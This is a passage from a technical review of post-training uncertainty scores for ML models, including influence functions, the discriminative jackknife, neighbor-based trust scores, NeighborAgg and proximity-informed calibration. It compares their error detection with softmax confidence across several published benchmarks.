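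The experiments compared RUE with three other scores that can be computed after training. The Laplace approximation uses the Hessian to estimate uncertainty but ignores how well the model fits nearby examples. Kernel density estimation measures how dense the training data are around the input. The third score resembles RUE but replaces the inverse Hessian with a single small gradient step. RUE detected errors better than all three on most datasets and at most error tolerances. Its performance varied widely by dataset. It detected errors well on the energy data, but no method reached an AUROC of 0.56 on the power-plant data.

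Schulam and Saria also turned the scores into predictive distributions and measured the negative log likelihood, which is lower when the distribution assigns more probability to the true value. RUE beat both the Laplace approximation and the gradient-step method on six of the eight datasets, but its lead over the gradient-step method was small, such as 2.54 against 2.55 on housing prices. Deep ensembles, which train several networks and compare their predictions, did better than RUE on all eight. The ensemble figures came from another paper, so the training conditions may differ.

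A regression model has no softmax confidence, so these results can't show whether RUE would beat softmax confidence on a classifier. Applying RUE to a two-class model also requires choosing whether to measure the spread in log-odds or in probabilities. With log-odds, the score contains no direct confidence factor, but with probabilities it contains a factor of approximately c(1 − c), where c is the confidence. That factor is 0.0196 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.24 at 0.60, so the score would partly repeat softmax confidence.

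Large classifiers also often fit nearly all their training examples, so the errors r_i are close to zero and the few examples they still fit poorly could dominate the score. Schulam and Saria's small networks, trained with strong regularization, would not have shown this problem.

### The discriminative jackknife

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) puts intervals around predictions instead of giving each a single score. Its method builds on the jackknife, which leaves out each training example in turn, refits the model and measures its error on that example. The original jackknife gives every interval the same width, the typical size of these errors, so the widths cannot rank predictions by uncertainty.

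The discriminative jackknife also measures how much the prediction for the new input changes when each training example is left out. For each example, it takes the prediction of a model fitted without that example, then adds and subtracts the model's error on the omitted example. The interval runs between low and high quantiles of these values, so it is wider when leaving out single examples changes the prediction a lot. The method uses influence functions to approximate the refitted models. Alaa and van der Schaar added a second-order term because the first-order estimate gave intervals of constant width in a simulation where some regions had much less data than others.

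They prove that intervals built for a target coverage of 90% contain the true value at least 80% of the time. The proof assumes an infinite series of influence terms, while the experiments used two. The guaranteed coverage is an average over new inputs and training sets, so the proof does not show that predictions with wider intervals are less accurate.

To test that, they ranked predictions on four regression datasets by interval width and measured how well the widths identified the largest 10% of errors. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

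| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.81 | 0.88 | no better than chance | 0.89 |

The jackknife tied for the best result on the yacht data and came second on the robot arm, but on the energy data it had the lowest value of the methods that beat chance. Its clearest advantage was coverage, which exceeded the 90% target on all four datasets.

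The comparison has a weakness as evidence about ranking, because each method ranked the errors of its own model and the models differed greatly in accuracy. On the yacht data, the mean squared error was 27 for the jackknife's network and 328 for the deep ensemble, whose intervals contained none of the true values. Yet the ensemble figures that Schulam and Saria quoted for the same dataset were far better than RUE's. The ensemble's poor result may therefore be due to how Alaa and van der Schaar trained it, using the same fixed settings for every method.

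They name scale as the method's main limitation, since the computation it requires grows with both the number of examples and the number of parameters. Their networks had two layers with 100 hidden units.

### Influential examples compared with nearest neighbors

Comparing influence with distance can also help detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, reasoned that the training images that most help a normal prediction should also be close to the input in the network's feature space, and that an adversarial image should break this link. In their CIFAR-10 example, a photograph's 25 nearest neighbors and 25 most helpful training images lie close together, but for the altered version the two groups are far apart.

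For each input image, Cohen and colleagues' detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images and records each one's distance from the input and its rank among the input's nearest neighbors. A logistic regression is trained on these distances and ranks to separate normal images from adversarial ones. Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on three image datasets and six attack methods, and reported better detection than other leading methods, including one based on the p-values of deep kNN.

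Cohen and colleagues discarded every image that the network misclassified before the attack, so the test included none of its ordinary mistakes. The detector also learned from examples of successful attacks. To detect ordinary mistakes, it would need labelled examples of them, and a well-trained network makes few.

Influence and distance may also agree on an ordinary mistake. If the network places a blurred cat among the dogs, the training examples that most support the label "dog" are probably its nearest neighbors too, so both checks would support the wrong answer.

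Each check requires computing the influence of every training image on the input. Cohen and colleagues called their method time-consuming and cut the house-number dataset to 49,000 training images to make the computation manageable.

### Instability in deep networks

All these methods depend on influence estimates that may not match the results of retraining. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither assumption usually holds for a deep network. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining and called the estimates "fragile" because their accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the regularization and the test input.

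Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They trained several networks on MNIST, deleted randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. They measured the actual changes by retraining, both from the original starting point and from the trained parameters.

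| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained network | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence estimates were poor predictors of both kinds of retraining, but they matched the last column, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts with the trained network and raises the loss on the deleted example, while penalizing changes in the predictions for the training data and movement of the parameters. Influence functions therefore estimate how the current network would respond to a small local correction.

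Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch with retraining to three causes:

- Retraining from the original starting point can end at a different minimum, while influence estimates describe the area around the current one.
- Researchers add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which holds the parameters close to their trained values.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues it, and this changes the network in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted example.

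The remaining errors, from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian only roughly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

This makes Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 less surprising. They started retraining from the already trained parameters, used a network with only 2,616 parameters, and looked at the 100 most influential examples. Deleting a random example has a much smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from the other changes that retraining causes.

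These findings weaken the case for applying RUE to deep classifiers. RUE is meant to estimate how much a prediction would vary between models trained on different data, but influence estimates stay close to a single trained network. A bootstrap sample also leaves out about 37% of the training examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed. RUE's spread may still be a useful measure of sensitivity, but it needs to be tested directly as a score.

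### Recent attribution methods and the evidence against softmax

Researchers have since found ways to estimate influence more accurately and with less computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the main techniques. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer, which avoids the thousands of iterations that the older LiSSA method often needs. TRAK combines approximations from a few saved copies of the model, and SOURCE accounts for the path of training instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi still describe applying influence functions to deep networks as an open challenge. Their evaluation covers tracing predictions to training examples and detecting wrong labels. Much of the recent work aims at larger models, including tracing language-model answers to their training text.

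Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) come closer to a support score in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They measure how much more uncertain the model would be about an input if a group of training examples were missing. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction, and compute the change in uncertainty from the ratio of the variances with and without the group. If withholding a group doubles the variance, for example, the information lost is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats.

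Unlike Koh and Liang's formula, this calculation needs no test label. It doesn't use the training labels either, because the variance depends only on the inputs. A photograph whose training neighbors are all herons would get the same score as one whose neighbors are half herons and half cranes, if the training images were arranged in the same way. Tailor and colleagues note that their score for a single example resembles relative influence without the sign. They tested it by removing influential examples, tracing planted attacks to the responsible training data, and selecting small training sets, but did not test it on prediction errors.

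None of these works ranks a classifier's ordinary mistakes by an influence score and compares the result with softmax confidence. Schulam and Saria, and Alaa and van der Schaar, rank real prediction errors, but only for regression. Cohen and colleagues use classifiers but exclude their ordinary mistakes. The case for influence as a support score for classifiers therefore rests on theory and on evidence from related tasks. A fair test would need to compare predictions of nearly equal confidence, since influence computed with the predicted label already reflects much of that confidence. It would also need a neighbor search in the penultimate layer as a baseline, because the normalized influence score is close to such a search but takes far more computation.

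## Tests of neighbor scores against softmax confidence

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score beat softmax confidence on small tables of measurements but gave little or no gain on images. They were testing their own score, so comparisons by other researchers are useful. The cleanest comparison is to train a classifier once and rank the same predictions by each score. Xiong and colleagues did this in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, using the trust score as a baseline for their own method, NeighborAgg.

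### How NeighborAgg learns from neighbors and probabilities

The trust score reduces an input's neighbors to one ratio and ignores the classifier's probabilities. NeighborAgg passes both to a small neural network, which learns how much to rely on each. With C classes, it scores a prediction as follows:

1. It finds the K nearest training examples in every class and turns each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). This gives a list h of C × K similarities.
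2. It takes the classifier's probabilities for all C classes as a second list, p.
3. It multiplies h by a weight matrix W_h and p by a weight matrix W_p. Each product has one number per class.
4. It combines these 2C numbers in one more layer and applies a softmax, which gives a new probability for every class.
5. The score is the new probability of the class that the original classifier predicted.

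Xiong and colleagues fit the weights to raise the new probability of the true class on validation data, which are labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. Training examples would be a poor choice because the classifier usually gets them right.

Suppose a classifier predicts class B with a confidence of 0.90, but the nearest stored example of A is 0.2 away (similarity 0.82) and the nearest stored example of B is 1.5 away (similarity 0.22). A simplified NeighborAgg might add 4 times the similarity to 2 times the probability for each class. The totals are 3.47 for A and 2.69 for B, and applying softmax to them gives B a score of 0.31. With weights of 1 and 4 instead, the totals are 1.22 and 3.82, and B scores 0.93. The same neighbors can overturn a confident prediction or hardly affect it, depending on the weights the network learned from the validation data.

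The learned weights seem to trade off the two sources. On the Landsat dataset, classes with smaller neighbor weights had larger probability weights, with a correlation of −0.90, but that correlation is based on only six classes.

NeighborAgg is a second classifier that checks the first. If it outperforms softmax confidence, the gain may come from the neighbors, from better use of the full list of probabilities, or from the extra labelled data. The trust score fits no weights, so it is a purer test of how useful the neighbors are by themselves.

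### Results on tables and images

The main results for tabular data cover three datasets: LetterRecognition (26 letters, 16 measurements each), Landsat (satellite data, 36 measurements) and CardDefault (two classes, 23 measurements). Xiong and colleagues used 40% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network with two hidden layers on each, and computed distances using the original measurements.

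The image tests used small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and a ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-10. The tests measured distances between the features each network computed. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs. For the random forest, which has no softmax layer, "confidence" means the largest class probability.

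| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | Logistic regression | 85.3 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| LetterRecognition | Random forest | 93.9 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| LetterRecognition | Neural network | 90.7 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 88.1 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 90.3 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
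| Landsat | Neural network | 84.4 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| CardDefault | Logistic regression | 65.2 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| CardDefault | Random forest | 68.9 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| CardDefault | Neural network | 69.0 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 90.5 | 90.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Small convolutional network | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.5 |

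The trust score beats raw confidence in five of the twelve rows, ties in one and loses in six. NeighborAgg beats it in all twelve, but the margin is less than one point on FashionMNIST and for two of the three classifiers on CardDefault.

On LetterRecognition, the trust score performs much better than confidence for logistic regression but worse for the other two classifiers. All three use the same stored examples and distances, so an input's trust score depends on the classifier only through the predicted class. The classifiers differ in which predictions they get wrong. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes, so it probably misreads many letters whose neighbors carry the right label. The more flexible classifiers get many of these letters right, and the neighbors are misleading more often on the errors that remain.

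Temperature scaling raised the neural network's AUROC by about three points on both LetterRecognition and Landsat. This is surprisingly large, since Rabanser and Papernot saw almost no change in the ranking of errors on CIFAR-100. On Landsat, it cut the trust score's lead from 3.7 points to 1.0, so much of that lead came from a weak baseline that fitting a single parameter on validation data could improve.

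The results also depend on the metric. On FashionMNIST, the trust score and confidence have the same AUROC, but the trust score has the higher AUPR-Error, 47.3 against 44.2. On Landsat, the trust score has a higher AUROC than the neural network's temperature-scaled confidence but a lower AUPR-Error, 41.9 against 46.2. NeighborAgg's gains are largest in AUPR-Error. For the random forest on LetterRecognition, its AUPR-Error is 72.2, compared with 51.4 for confidence.

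### Estimating the missing accuracies

Xiong and colleagues do not report how accurate their classifiers were, so it is hard to tell from the table alone whether neighbors help weak classifiers more than strong ones. However, their other results limit the possible answers. Besides the AUROC, they give the average precision for correct predictions (APC), which is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, averaged as more of the correct ones are accepted. By the time a system accepts a randomly chosen correct prediction, it has already accepted, on average, a fraction 1 − AUROC of all the errors. Dividing the number of these accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions gives at least as large a share as dividing it by the number of all predictions. It follows that

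error rate ≤ (1 − APC) / (1 − AUROC)

For the random forest on LetterRecognition, confidence has an APC of 0.9948 and an AUROC of 0.9394, so the error rate is at most 0.0052 / 0.0606, or about 9%. The limit is about the same for the neural network and about 30% for logistic regression. Logistic regression's true error rate was probably much higher than the random forest's, since its confidence has a lower AUROC but a higher AUPR-Error, 61.3 against 51.4.

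Scores that perform close to chance give a tighter estimate of a model's error rate. A random score has an AUPR-Error equal to the error rate and an APC equal to the accuracy, and a slightly better score should exceed both by a little. On CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues also tested a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from each class's average features, adjusted for how the features vary. Its AUROC was 0.56, its AUPR-Error 0.23 and its APC 0.83. The ResNet-50 was therefore wrong on roughly a fifth of the images, compared with 6% for Jiang and colleagues' network. The trust score's results on CardDefault also suggest an error rate of about a fifth.

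For MNIST, the limit on the error rate is 11%. Softmax confidence has nearly the same AUROC and AUPR-Error on MNIST as on FashionMNIST, which is normally the harder dataset, so the MNIST network was probably much less accurate than Jiang and colleagues' network, which reached 99%. This may be why Xiong and colleagues found that the trust score gained 5.9 points on MNIST, while Jiang and colleagues found almost no gain.

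### Which parts of NeighborAgg matter

Xiong and colleagues trained two reduced versions of NeighborAgg on seven tabular datasets to separate the sources of the gain. NeighOnly receives only the neighbor similarities, and ProbOnly receives only the classifier's probabilities. The full version beat both on almost all datasets. The researchers report a gain of 8.8% on SensorLessDrive, which has 11 classes, and 3% on BankMarketing, which has two.

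ProbOnly is a fairer baseline for NeighborAgg than raw confidence because ProbOnly and NeighborAgg both learn from the validation labels, which raw confidence does not use. With the five neighbors per class suggested for tabular data, the full NeighborAgg model has about 5,400 weights on LetterRecognition, fitted on 2,000 validation examples. Adding those examples to the classifier's training data instead would have enlarged that data by a quarter.

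NeighOnly, a learned function of several neighbors per class, did better than the trust score, a fixed ratio of two distances. The comparison may be a little unfair to the trust score because Xiong and colleagues ran its official code, which leaves the density filter off by default, while Jiang and colleagues had tuned the filter on their tables. On Adult, a two-class dataset, both versions that use the classifier's probabilities beat both scores that rely on neighbors alone.

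Learning the weights also mattered. If W_h averages the similarities within each class and W_p leaves the probabilities unchanged, NeighborAgg is equivalent to a simple graph convolutional network, which averages information over linked examples. Xiong and colleagues tested such networks on the image datasets. The simplest had an AUROC of 91.4 on MNIST, 90.3 on FashionMNIST and 84.1 on CIFAR-10, all within about a point of the AUROC for softmax confidence.

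Neighbor scores require modest extra computation. Searching for the neighbors of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took about 14 seconds on a GPU and 46 seconds on a CPU, compared with 47 seconds to classify the same images with a ResNet-18.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared softmax confidence with other scores on six medical image datasets. The only neighbor score was the trust score, which they computed in the penultimate layer with the whole training set as the reference. DUQ measures the distance to a central point for each class, but it requires a specially trained network. Most of the remaining methods use the network's outputs, either directly or averaged over several versions of the network.

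No method beat softmax confidence consistently. The trust score did well on four datasets but significantly worse than the other methods on TissueMNIST, which contains microscope images of kidney cells, and on the RSNA chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues then plotted the penultimate features in two dimensions and found that the classes were less well separated in those two datasets. Poor separation is a reasonable explanation, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and a two-dimensional plot can distort distances between points with hundreds of coordinates.

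The kidney-cell classifier had the lowest accuracy of the four multi-class models, at 66%. If neighbor scores were most useful for inaccurate classifiers, the trust score should have done well on this one.

Two details weaken the good results. The breast ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, a fifth of them used for testing. At 74% accuracy, the test set contains only about 40 errors, so small differences between scoring methods mean little. In the two-class tasks, Bernhardt and colleagues moved the cut-off for a positive diagnosis away from 0.5 so that about 20% of healthy validation cases would be flagged. They used the probability of the predicted class as the confidence even when it was below 0.5, so their baseline for these tasks is not quite the largest class probability.

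In repeat tests with two other network designs, again no method consistently beat softmax confidence. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them, the cut-off that accepted 80% of correct predictions still accepted a very high share of the errors.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) presented FD-Shifts, the largest of these comparisons to include a distance score. It covers ordinary test images, images with artificial corruptions, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. They found that no published method beat softmax confidence across this range.

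FD-Shifts does not include a neighbor score. The closest score it tests is the Mahalanobis distance, on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives this score's AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Classifier trained on | Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
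| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | Ordinary | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | New subtypes of known classes | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 | New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 208 | 185 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |

The Mahalanobis distance is better only when the images come from classes the network never learned. For those two rows, Jaeger and colleagues excluded ordinary mistakes on known classes, so they measure how well a score finds unfamiliar images.

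The Mahalanobis distance's poor result in FD-Shifts is weak evidence against neighbor scores. That distance summarizes each class by its average, whereas a neighbor search can represent a class that forms several separate clusters. Xiong and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance and the neighbor-based trust score on the same predictions, and the trust score's AUROC was 20 to 31 points higher on the three image datasets. However, Shin and Kim also found that feature-distance scores used alone trail softmax confidence on ImageNet.

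In the benchmark, rounding also worsened the softmax baseline. Programs usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values very close to 1. When the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17 or more, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, so these predictions all get the same score. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 85.9 with 32-bit numbers and 94.9 with 64-bit numbers. The effect was negligible for the smaller convolutional networks, which were less confident.

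Rounding alone could therefore make a support score beat softmax confidence by nine points. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax. Rounding might also explain why temperature scaling helped Xiong and colleagues' neural networks so much, but another possible explanation is that temperature scaling reorders inputs that have different numbers of rival classes.

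Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC to AURC because AURC also rewards a more accurate classifier. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC for the same reason, since some methods change the classifier and users care about the errors that go undetected. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than averaging predictions over random dropout. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC, 67.0 against 72.7 for ConfidNet. The choice of metric matters less for the trust score and NeighborAgg because they leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

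### More recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks mostly compare softmax confidence with methods that do not use training examples. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. The main families of methods add an "abstain" class to the network, train a separate part of the network to select predictions, or compute a score from the network's outputs. Differences among most methods were not statistically significant across the tasks. This supports the view that softmax confidence is hard to beat, but it provides little evidence about neighbor scores.

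*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On unaltered test images, this consistency score did worse than softmax confidence for every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

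Their explanation is that a small change can flip a label only if the top logits are close together, and softmax confidence already reflects how close they are. The score did add information on images corrupted by noise, but not under other kinds of shift. Kalita and Singh also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which no single score dominated on medical images under distribution shift.

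The recent score closest to a neighbor test is Capelli and colleagues' layer-agreement score, which had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares softmax confidence with the distance to the average features of the predicted class, but for only one network. Neither directly tests the trust score on a large modern classifier.

### Is the classifier too simple for its data?

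The results above suggest that neighbors help most when the classifier is too simple for its data. The table compares the studies. A positive number means that the trust score had a higher AUROC than raw softmax confidence, with differences given in points out of 100. "At least" marks accuracies calculated from the upper limit on the error rate.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | Trust score against confidence | Source |
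|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | Logistic regression | at least 70% | +10.5 | Xiong and colleagues |
| LetterRecognition | Random forest | at least 91% | −3.0 | Xiong and colleagues |
| LetterRecognition | Neural network | at least 91% | −2.2 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | at least 82% | +3.5 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Landsat | Random forest | at least 87% | −1.7 | Xiong and colleagues |
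| Landsat | Neural network | at least 86% | +3.7 | Xiong and colleagues |
| CardDefault | All three | about 80% | −3.6 to −9.2 | Xiong and colleagues |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | at least 89% | +5.9 | Xiong and colleagues |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.1% | little or no gain | Jiang and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | Small convolutional network | at least 89% | 0.0 | Xiong and colleagues |
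| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | about 80% | +3.3 | Xiong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 93.6% | little or no gain | Jiang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional network | 70.5% | essentially negative | Jiang and colleagues |
| Abdominal CT slices | ResNet-18 | 90% | did well | Bernhardt and colleagues |
| Colon tissue | ResNet-18 | 84% | did well | Bernhardt and colleagues |
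| Breast ultrasound | ResNet-18 | 74% | did well | Bernhardt and colleagues |
| Kidney cells | ResNet-18 | 66% | clearly worse | Bernhardt and colleagues |

Some of the evidence fits. Within each tabular dataset, the trust score does better relative to confidence for logistic regression than for the random forest, by 5 to 14 points. Logistic regression is the most favorable model for the trust score on all three datasets when confidence is temperature-scaled. Against raw confidence, the neural network is more favorable on Landsat. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results also fit, since the trust score beats confidence with the weaker networks but not with the stronger ones.

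However, the trust score does not always outperform softmax confidence when a model's accuracy is low. It did worse on CIFAR-100 and on the kidney cells, where the networks misclassified about 30% and 34% of the images. It also did worse on CardDefault, even for logistic regression.

These failures have causes that do not apply to the letter example. On LetterRecognition, the measurements contain enough information to tell the letters apart, and a neighbor search can use information that logistic regression cannot. On CardDefault, the AUROC of confidence stays between 65 and 69 whichever classifier produces it, which suggests that the measurements do not determine who will default. The classes overlap, so the nearest customer's label predicts poorly. On the kidney cells, the distances come from the network's own features, which probably do not separate the classes that the network confuses.

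I therefore hypothesize that neighbor scores help when the feature space separates the classes better than the classifier does. A simple classifier on informative measurements meets this condition, but an inaccurate deep network often does not when the neighbors come from its own features. The hypothesis rests on a few datasets and on accuracies that I partly inferred, so it still needs checking on new data.

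If the condition holds, replacing the classifier is also worth considering. On LetterRecognition, as measured by the APC, an average of 1.5% of the predictions accepted from logistic regression were wrong with the trust score, compared with 0.5% for the random forest using its own confidence. Switching to the random forest therefore helped more than adding the trust score to logistic regression. NeighborAgg did bring logistic regression down to 0.3%, but logistic regression makes more mistakes than the random forest, so it has fewer correct predictions to accept and would still leave more cases for a person to handle.

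## What neighbor distance adds once softmax confidence is known

A neighbor score can rank errors well and still be redundant for anyone who already knows the softmax confidence. It adds information only if, among predictions with the same confidence, the classifier is right more often on inputs near stored examples than on inputs far from them, or the reverse. In symbols, distance adds nothing when

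P(correct | confidence = p, distance = d₁) = P(correct | confidence = p, distance = d₂)

for every confidence p and every pair of distances d₁ and d₂.

Kalita and Singh consider scores that track how a prediction changes when the image is slightly altered. They prove that such a score cannot improve the best ranking available from confidence if, once confidence is known, the score doesn't change the probability that a prediction is right. The argument works for any extra score, because the highest possible AUROC comes from ranking predictions by their true probability of being right, given everything known about them. For the same reason, extra information never harms the best possible combination. If a combined score ranks errors worse than confidence does alone, the cause is how the researchers combined the scores.

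Their theorem holds all the logits fixed, which is stricter than holding the confidence fixed. A neighbor score that improves on confidence may only be recovering information already in the logits, such as how many rival classes an input has. A gain over softmax confidence is therefore weaker evidence for the value of training examples than a gain over the best logit-based score.

In Kalita and Singh's experiments on 16 convolutional networks, a consistency score had an AUROC of 0.82 by itself. The score has two components: the share of alterations that leave the predicted label unchanged, and the average change in confidence. Adding both to a logistic regression that already used the confidence and the gap between the top two logits changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

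### Accuracy at matched confidence

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the matched comparison for 504 networks trained on ImageNet. Xiong's earlier method, NeighborAgg, feeds neighbors and probabilities to a second network, so it cannot isolate what distance adds.

Each image's "proximity" was exp(−d), where d was its average distance to its ten nearest neighbors in the network's penultimate layer. A high proximity means that the image lies in a crowded region. The neighbors were held-out validation images, and their labels were not used. Proximity therefore measures how unusual an input is, while the trust score and conformity measure whether nearby examples support the predicted class.

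The comparison had five steps:

1. Sort the images by proximity into five equal groups and keep the highest and the lowest.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the high-proximity group and match each to an image in the low-proximity group with similar confidence.
3. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the low-proximity group.
4. Discard every pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
5. Compare the accuracy of the two matched sets.

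Images in crowded regions get higher softmax confidence on average, so without matching images on confidence, a difference in accuracy could come just from the difference in confidence.

At equal confidence, most networks were more accurate on the high-proximity images. This accuracy gap was statistically significant at the 5% level for over 80% of the networks, and for 72% after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for the many tests. More accurate networks tended to have larger gaps, and among them, vision transformers had larger gaps than convolutional networks. Temperature scaling did not noticeably shrink the gap.

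These percentages show that the effect is common, not that it is large. With 10,000 predictions in each set and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of about 1.1 percentage points is statistically significant. The p-values are probably also too small, because the test treats every entry as independent even though many images appear twice. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so each of the five groups has at most 10,000, and drawing 10,000 takes the whole group. Matching in both directions then adds many of the same images again.

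Overfitting may explain the effect. For low-proximity images, accuracy was 31.67 points higher on the training set than on the validation set, compared with 0.6 points for high-proximity images. A network that memorizes isolated training examples becomes confident in sparse regions even though it can't classify new images there accurately.

### From matched accuracy to a better ranking

The expected calibration error can be zero despite this problem. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model gives every input a confidence of 0.7. It is right on 50% of the low-proximity inputs and 90% of the high-proximity inputs, and the two groups are the same size. Overall accuracy is therefore 70%, so the expected calibration error is zero. Their proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) compares confidence with accuracy within each combination of confidence and proximity, and here it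 is 0.2.

Xiong and colleagues prove that PIECE is never smaller than the ordinary calibration error, but some of the measured difference is noise. They split the data into 150 cells for PIECE and 15 for the ordinary error, so each PIECE cell has fewer images and its measured accuracy varies more by chance.

They also propose a correction called ProCal. One version divides validation images into cells by confidence and proximity, then shifts each new confidence by half the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in its cell. In the example, the low-proximity inputs move from 0.7 to 0.6 and the high-proximity inputs from 0.7 to 0.8. The AUROC was 0.5 because all the confidences were tied, and it rises to 0.74.

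Another version of ProCal estimates the joint distribution of confidence and proximity for correct and for wrong validation predictions, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a new prediction is correct. This version cut the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 4.85% to 0.78% on iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plant and animal photographs with few examples of many species. Temperature scaling alone reduced the error to 2.03%, and temperature scaling followed by ProCal reduced it to 0.70%.

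Xiong and colleagues measured calibration, not error detection, so their results do not show how much the ranking improved. The invented example exaggerates the benefit because all its predictions start with the same confidence, whereas real confidences vary widely. A modest correction can only reorder predictions whose confidences are already close. If distance moves each confidence by at most 0.1, a prediction at 0.95 still ranks above one at 0.70. Distance can therefore add very little to the AUROC even when, at equal confidence, predictions near their neighbors are clearly more accurate than those far away.

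Confidence can also rank failures well across a whole dataset but poorly among cases with similar confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) tests this on a vision model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. The failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident quarter of image pairs to 6% in the most confident quarter. Within each quarter, confidence ranked failures close to chance, but a probe (a small model trained on the network's features to predict failure) still separated them from successes. The probe learned from examples of failure, so this result shows that features can hold information that confidence lacks, but not that neighbor distance can extract it.

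### SIRC

A combined score has to use the extra information without degrading the ranking that softmax confidence already provides. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed an early method for this called softmax information retaining combination (SIRC). They considered a classifier that receives inputs from both known and unknown classes and should reject the unknown ones as well as its own mistakes.

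They found that scores built to detect unfamiliar inputs often do so at the expense of error detection, because they move ordinary mistakes closer to correct predictions. SIRC therefore lets a feature score have a large effect only when it is unusually low:

combined score = −(1 − c) × [1 + exp(−(s − a) / σ)]

Here c is the softmax confidence and s is the feature score, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary data. The constant a is μ − 3σ. Xia and Bouganis tried two feature scores. One is the magnitude of the feature vector, and the other is how much of the vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Neither uses neighbors or the predicted class.

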